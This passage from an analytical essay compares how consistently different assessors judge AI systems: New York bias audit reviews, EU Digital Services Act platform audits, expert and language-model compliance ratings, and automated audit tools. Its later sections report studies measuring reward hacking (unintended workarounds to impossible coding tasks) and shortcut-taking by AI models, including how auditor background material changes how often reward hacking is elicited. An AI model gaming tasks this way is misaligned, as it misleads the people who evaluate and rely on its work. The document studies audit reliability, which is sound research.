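The objection is right about the decision itself. A mistaken finding gives the company some extra work but seldom makes it lose its certificate, so two certifiers will probably agree more often than two accessibility auditors who apply WCAG's all-or-nothing rule. But some of that agreement would be due to chance. If each certifier eventually approved 95% of its clients regardless of quality, two certifiers would still agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

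As with website repairs, fixing the problems an auditor finds leaves the ones the auditor missed. Suppose a company has ten real gaps in its controls, and each of two auditors would independently find six. Once it fixed those six, the company would get the same certificate from either auditor, with four gaps left. On average, both auditors would miss only one or two of the same gaps, so which gaps remained would depend largely on which auditor the company hired.

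Before issuing a certificate, the certifier has to verify that the company has corrected any major problems, but for minor ones it needs only an acceptable plan to correct them. Two auditors who find the same problem may disagree about whether it is major, and therefore about whether the company has to fix it before being certified.

The yearly surveillance audits give certifiers another chance to find what they missed, especially if they send a different auditor. These audits normally cover less than the first one did.

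## What happened when AI was assessed more than once

Nobody appears to have published two independent full audits of the same AI system or company. The closest comparisons each cover only part of an audit. Two government offices reviewed the same published bias audits, audit firms applied the same legal duties to different platforms, and researchers had several people or language models judge the same material.

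Assessors can disagree about facts, interpretation or test method. Suppose two auditors examine the bank's chatbot. They might disagree about whether it ever misstated a fee, which better records could settle. They might agree that it misstates a fee in one conversation in 1,000 but disagree about whether this breaches the standard. Or one might ask it simple questions while the other tries to trick it, and they could then reach opposite conclusions even if both reported accurately what they saw. Most of the documented disagreements about AI concern interpretation or method.

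### New York's bias audits, reviewed twice

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law that requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of their hiring tools. It reviewed the audits published by 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits government agencies, reviewed the same 32 and reported its results in December 2025. It found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

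If each of the 17 violations was at a different company, and they included the one problem the department found, the two offices agreed on only 16 of the 32 companies, with a kappa of 0.06. Agreement would be higher if some companies had several violations.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The formula for the impact ratio is precise but settles few of these questions. For example, two reviewers can accept every ratio in an audit and still disagree about whether the auditor was independent.

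The Comptroller blamed the department's method. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and it did not consult the city's technology office. If the Comptroller is right, the gap resembles the one between a student who overlooked a form and one who found it, and is weak evidence of how often two careful reviewers would differ.

The gap between the department's findings and the Comptroller's may have other explanations. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it declined to commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations, so nobody has established how many were real. The Comptroller's staff were also evaluating the department, which gave them a reason to look hard for anything it had missed. The department agreed to strengthen its reviews and consult the technology office. If the department and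 the Comptroller's staff both reviewed a new set of audits after these changes, any remaining gap would show more clearly how differently they interpret the law.

### Audit firms under the Digital Services Act

The first yearly audits of large platforms and search engines appeared in late 2024. Each of the 19 services had one auditor, so the reports show how audit firms assessed the same duty at different companies. A difference between two reports can therefore come from the audit firm, the service or both.

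One duty allows a nearly controlled comparison of auditors because the relevant fact was the same for every platform. Platforms must cooperate with out-of-court bodies that settle disputes with users, but the European Commission had not yet published its list of these bodies. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found three responses. The auditor of the fashion retailer Zalando declined to give an opinion because the duty could not be tested. Some reports put such duties out of scope, and others gave a positive conclusion because the platform had prepared as far as it could. KPMG itself audits platforms under the Act, so it is not neutral, but this comparison required only reading the published reports.

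The firms also differed in what they accepted as evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how four of the reports assessed three duties that involve algorithms. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
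| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission investigation |
| Target no advertising by sensitive data, such as health | Noted that advertisers cannot select sensitive categories | Noted that advertisers' contracts make them responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocks advertisements with forbidden keywords |

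The disagreement in the second row is over how to interpret the ban on profiling, which applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. If the platform can rely on the age a user states, an auditor has little to test. If it also has to notice when a self-declared adult behaves like a 13-year-old, the auditor has to measure how well the platform's software guesses ages. When a platform profiles a 13-year-old who lied about their age, one auditor could therefore report a violation and another could consider the case irrelevant.

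In the first row, the same firm, EY, used different methods. It compared actual recommendations at YouTube but checked only whether the options were available at Facebook and Instagram, where an option that did nothing would have passed. Hiring the same firm therefore does not guarantee the same test, although EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted being unable to verify something, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A ranking of platforms by audit results may therefore partly reflect how candid their auditors were.

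These differences arose even though 17 of the 19 reports followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial statements. The standard offers auditors ways to gather evidence, such as inspecting records, interviewing staff and repeating a procedure, but does not specify how to test a recommendation algorithm. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that financial auditors rely on standards and methods that took decades to develop, while platforms still report in different formats and use different metrics.

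### X changes its auditor

For the second yearly round of audits under the Digital Services Act, 17 of the 19 companies kept their auditors, while AliExpress and X (formerly Twitter) hired new ones. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* describes what happened at X, the closest case to a repeated audit under the Act so far.

FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, gave the company negative opinions on parts of its duties to assess and reduce risks to society. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affects these risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced that assessment. No other auditor in the first round gave a negative opinion on these duties. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and replaced the firm with BDO, which gave no conclusion on any duty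 that the Commission was investigating.

BDO's silence does not contradict FTI's findings. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where a duty is under investigation, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. FTI had not followed this advice, so the two firms disagreed about when an auditor should give an opinion at all. X's practices may also have changed in the year between the audits. The effect on anyone relying on the audits was still large, because a negative opinion disappeared without any auditor finding that X had improved.

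The other auditors' conclusions on these duties were mostly positive or "positive with comments". Albert reports that they mainly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Auditors can easily agree on whether a platform has done this. Three firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists EY as the auditor of five of the eight social media platforms. Agreement among so few firms, most of them following the same industry guidance, is weak evidence that an outsider would have reached the same conclusions.

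### Lawyers rating compliance with the EU AI Act

An experiment can give every assessor the same evidence, so that they disagree mainly because they interpret it differently or overlook something. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that scores loan applicants. Each excerpt addressed one article of the EU AI Act. Six legal experts whose specialisms included regulation attended the same training session. Each excerpt was then rated by three of them, from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant).

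Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha. This measure is read like kappa, but it works with any number of raters and can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Two experts caused much of the disagreement. On a five-point scale, one rated systems about 0.9 points too low on average and the other 0.6 points too high. Without these two, alpha rises to 0.79. A certifier could reduce such differences by having all its auditors rate the same practice cases and showing them who is unusually strict or lenient. The remaining disagreements would be harder to remove. In the worst one, one expert rated a credit-scoring system's risk management 1 and the other two rated it 5.

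The experts could also mark a rating as difficult, but seldom did. The students who rated web pages in 2016 were similarly confident about ratings that were wrong, so asking assessors which of their judgements are doubtful may work no better for AI than for accessibility.

Agreement on real systems could well be lower. The researchers had steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance, and 31% of all ratings were 5s, which suggests that the experts easily recognised most of those excerpts. The excerpts were also short and self-contained, whereas a real assessor would have to find the relevant passages in a much larger file, decide whether the file was complete, and perhaps check it against the system itself. Real files are hard to study because companies publish almost none of them.

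### Two coders and a companion chatbot

The lowest agreement in this field comes from an audit of a chatbot's memory. For *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a companion chatbot called Lita, which nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Ikeda and Ishikawa then compared Lita's statements about itself, such as its claim that conversations had changed it, with users' opinions and the system's records.

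Lita was supposed to merge similar observations about its users and itself, and to raise its confidence in an observation each time it recurred. It did neither. The software compared observations by splitting them into words at the spaces, but Lita wrote in Japanese, which has no spaces between words. Anyone with access to the records could easily confirm that the confidence attached to each of these 586 observations stayed at its starting value.

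The researchers then estimated that Lita would have merged 25.5% of its 184 observations about itself if the comparison had worked. They based this on a language model, GPT-4o, which judged whether one observation made another redundant. To check the model, two members of the team independently judged 100 pairs of observations, using the same wording as the model's instructions.

| | Coder B: redundant | Coder B: not redundant |
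|---|---|---|
| Coder A: redundant | 9 | 27 |
| Coder A: not redundant | 15 | 49 |

The coders agreed on 58 pairs. Given how often each chose "redundant", they would have agreed on about 57 by chance, so kappa was only 0.02. Coder A chose "redundant" for 36 pairs and coder B for 24, but a difference in strictness can't explain the low agreement. If B had only been stricter, A would also have chosen "redundant" for nearly all of B's 24 pairs, but A did so for only nine.

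This left no firm reference for checking the headline estimate. When the researchers corrected the model's errors using the 58 pairs on which the coders agreed, the estimate rose to 37.5%, with a 95% interval from 22% to 56%. It was 63% with coder A alone as the reference and 52% with coder B alone. All three exceed the model's own figure because the model rejected 93% of the pairs it considered, so if even a small share of those were real matches, correcting for them adds many merges.

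The model's classifications also changed with the language of the instructions. When the researchers translated the instructions into English and had the model classify 398 of the pairs again, it classified 0.3% as redundant, compared with 5.8% under the Japanese version.

Ikeda and Ishikawa's main finding, that two of Lita's three memory stores never worked as designed, does not depend on any of these judgements. An AI audit report can likewise contain both solid facts and very unstable judgements, and a single overall verdict would hide the difference. The instability came to light only when a second person rated the same pairs, so few audit reports would reveal it.

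### Language models as auditors of AI

Several recent studies use language models as auditors. In the AIReg-Bench experiment, ten models rated the same excerpts as the legal experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A median cancels out individual strictness, so it is easier to match than any one expert's ratings, which helps explain why the model's result looks better than the experts' agreement with each other. On the credit-scoring system rated 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5, so a model that also gave it a 5 would score perfectly, even though one expert saw a clear violation. OpenAI's o3-mini was much too lenient, rating 54% of the excerpts above the median and only 2% below it.

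Newer models also differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had three models audit 300 AI-written solutions to hard science problems. The models looked for shortcuts, where an AI reaches the right answer by guessing or searching when the problem was meant to test whether it could derive the answer.

| Auditor | Solutions flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.8% |
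| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% |
| At least two of the three | 29.5% |
| All three | 22.0% |

Claude and Gemini agreed on 92.5% of the solutions, with a kappa of 0.81. Across all three models, kappa was 0.62. GPT-5.2 flagged so many more solutions than Gemini that, even if it had flagged everything Gemini did, the two would have disagreed on 20% of solutions and their kappa could not have exceeded 0.59. The same company would therefore appear to have far fewer shortcuts if Claude audited it than if GPT-5.2 did.

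Clearer instructions did not fix this. The researchers added rules to bring the auditors closer to human experts, but GPT-5.2 then flagged 73% of the solutions used for this adjustment, so they had to give it an earlier version of the instructions. A rule that corrects one auditor's leniency can make another too strict, so anyone who rewrites an audit standard needs to test the new wording on more than one auditor.

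Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. The final version, a majority vote of the three models, matched human experts on 75% of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. These figures give a kappa of about 0.45, well below the 0.81 between Claude and Gemini. In one case, an AI claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The auditor accepted this claim, but the expert calculated that the number was 23² × 1867. A calculator could have settled this factual disagreement. However, only one expert labelled each solution, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the expert's.

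Shared errors also appear when models judge from limited evidence. In *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026), five models judged from a final screenshot whether an AI agent had completed a computer task. Kappa between pairs ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. On Windows tasks, GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, and their kappa was 0.66. If agreement by chance is 50%, that kappa means they gave the same answer on 83% of tasks. Both must then have been wrong on about 18% of tasks, whereas if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 7%. Both models are old, but a newer one would still struggle to tell from a screenshot whether an agent had saved a file in the right folder. Showing auditors more than the screenshot would remedy this.

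### When the auditor also invents the test

The models in these studies judged material that already existed. Petri, a leading tool for automated audits, also generates the material. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and simulates everyone and everything in it, including the user and the software. The model under test responds, and a third model or a panel of models scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a behaviour such as cheating.

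In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied only the background material the auditor received. They tested three behaviours with four combinations of auditor and tested model, running each version about 20 times. The results were clearest for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks.

When the auditor received a real codebase as inspiration, the average score for reward hacking fell in two of the four combinations, from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. In the other two, it was near the minimum with or without the codebase. When the auditor received transcripts of the tested model's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the score rose in all four combinations, including from 1.7 to 6.1 in one. Most of this rise also appeared when the researchers supplied only the benchmark's abstract, so the auditor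 had apparently learned more about which scenarios would elicit reward hacking than about the particular model.

Two firms could therefore use the same tool on the same model, and one could report a serious problem while the other reported almost none, because of a few pages of background material. Both scores can be valid because they describe the model's behavior in different situations. The auditor designed the situations behind the 1.7 unaided, while those behind the 6.1 drew on more knowledge of how to provoke cheating. The 6.1 is more useful to a certifier who wants to know the worst a model might do. Neither score was designed to estimate how often the model cheats in ordinary use, which would require realistic situations.

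Slater and colleagues found no consistent change for sycophancy, where the model supports a bad code change under pressure from a user, or for compliance with harmful instructions. In the tests for harmful compliance, when GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the auditor, its provider's safeguards blocked the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had received the codebase, so the other sets of background material produced no audits.

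The judges who scored the transcripts agreed fairly well, with an alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 depending on the behaviour. But they all read the same transcripts, so their agreement doesn't reflect the variation between situations, which was very large for reward hacking. Reporting only the judges' agreement makes an automated audit look more repeatable than it is. A fairer test of repeatability would have two teams set up the whole audit separately.

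### How few AI audits anyone has repeated

There seems to be no case of two auditors independently conducting full audits of the same AI system. The company being audited has little reason to pay for a second audit that might contradict the first, and it can also prevent one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment when they share non-public information with assessors. The international network of AI safety institutes has run joint exercises in which several institutes tested the same models, but institutes that plan a test together are less independent than two certifiers who have had no contact.

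Averaging the existing figures would not give a general rate of agreement for AI audits, because the studies differ in their questions, raters and rating scales. Kappa ranges from 0.02 for two people judging redundancy to 0.81 for two models looking for shortcuts, and a certifier could not cite the higher figure as evidence that its own auditors agree.

The figures also leave out some of the ways two audit teams could differ. The legal experts, the two coders and the models that judged finished work all received the same material and the same question. Real auditors also choose which parts of a system to examine, which records to request and which staff to interview. Two full AI audits would probably produce less similar lists of problems than these figures suggest, unless discussion within each audit team removes more disagreement than it did among pairs of students.

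We can learn even less about certificates from these studies, because none of them had two certifiers decide independently whether the same company should pass. The New York reviews came closest to a verdict on compliance, but one of the two offices had skipped its own procedure. In the other cases, assessors disagreed about individual duties, documents or outputs.
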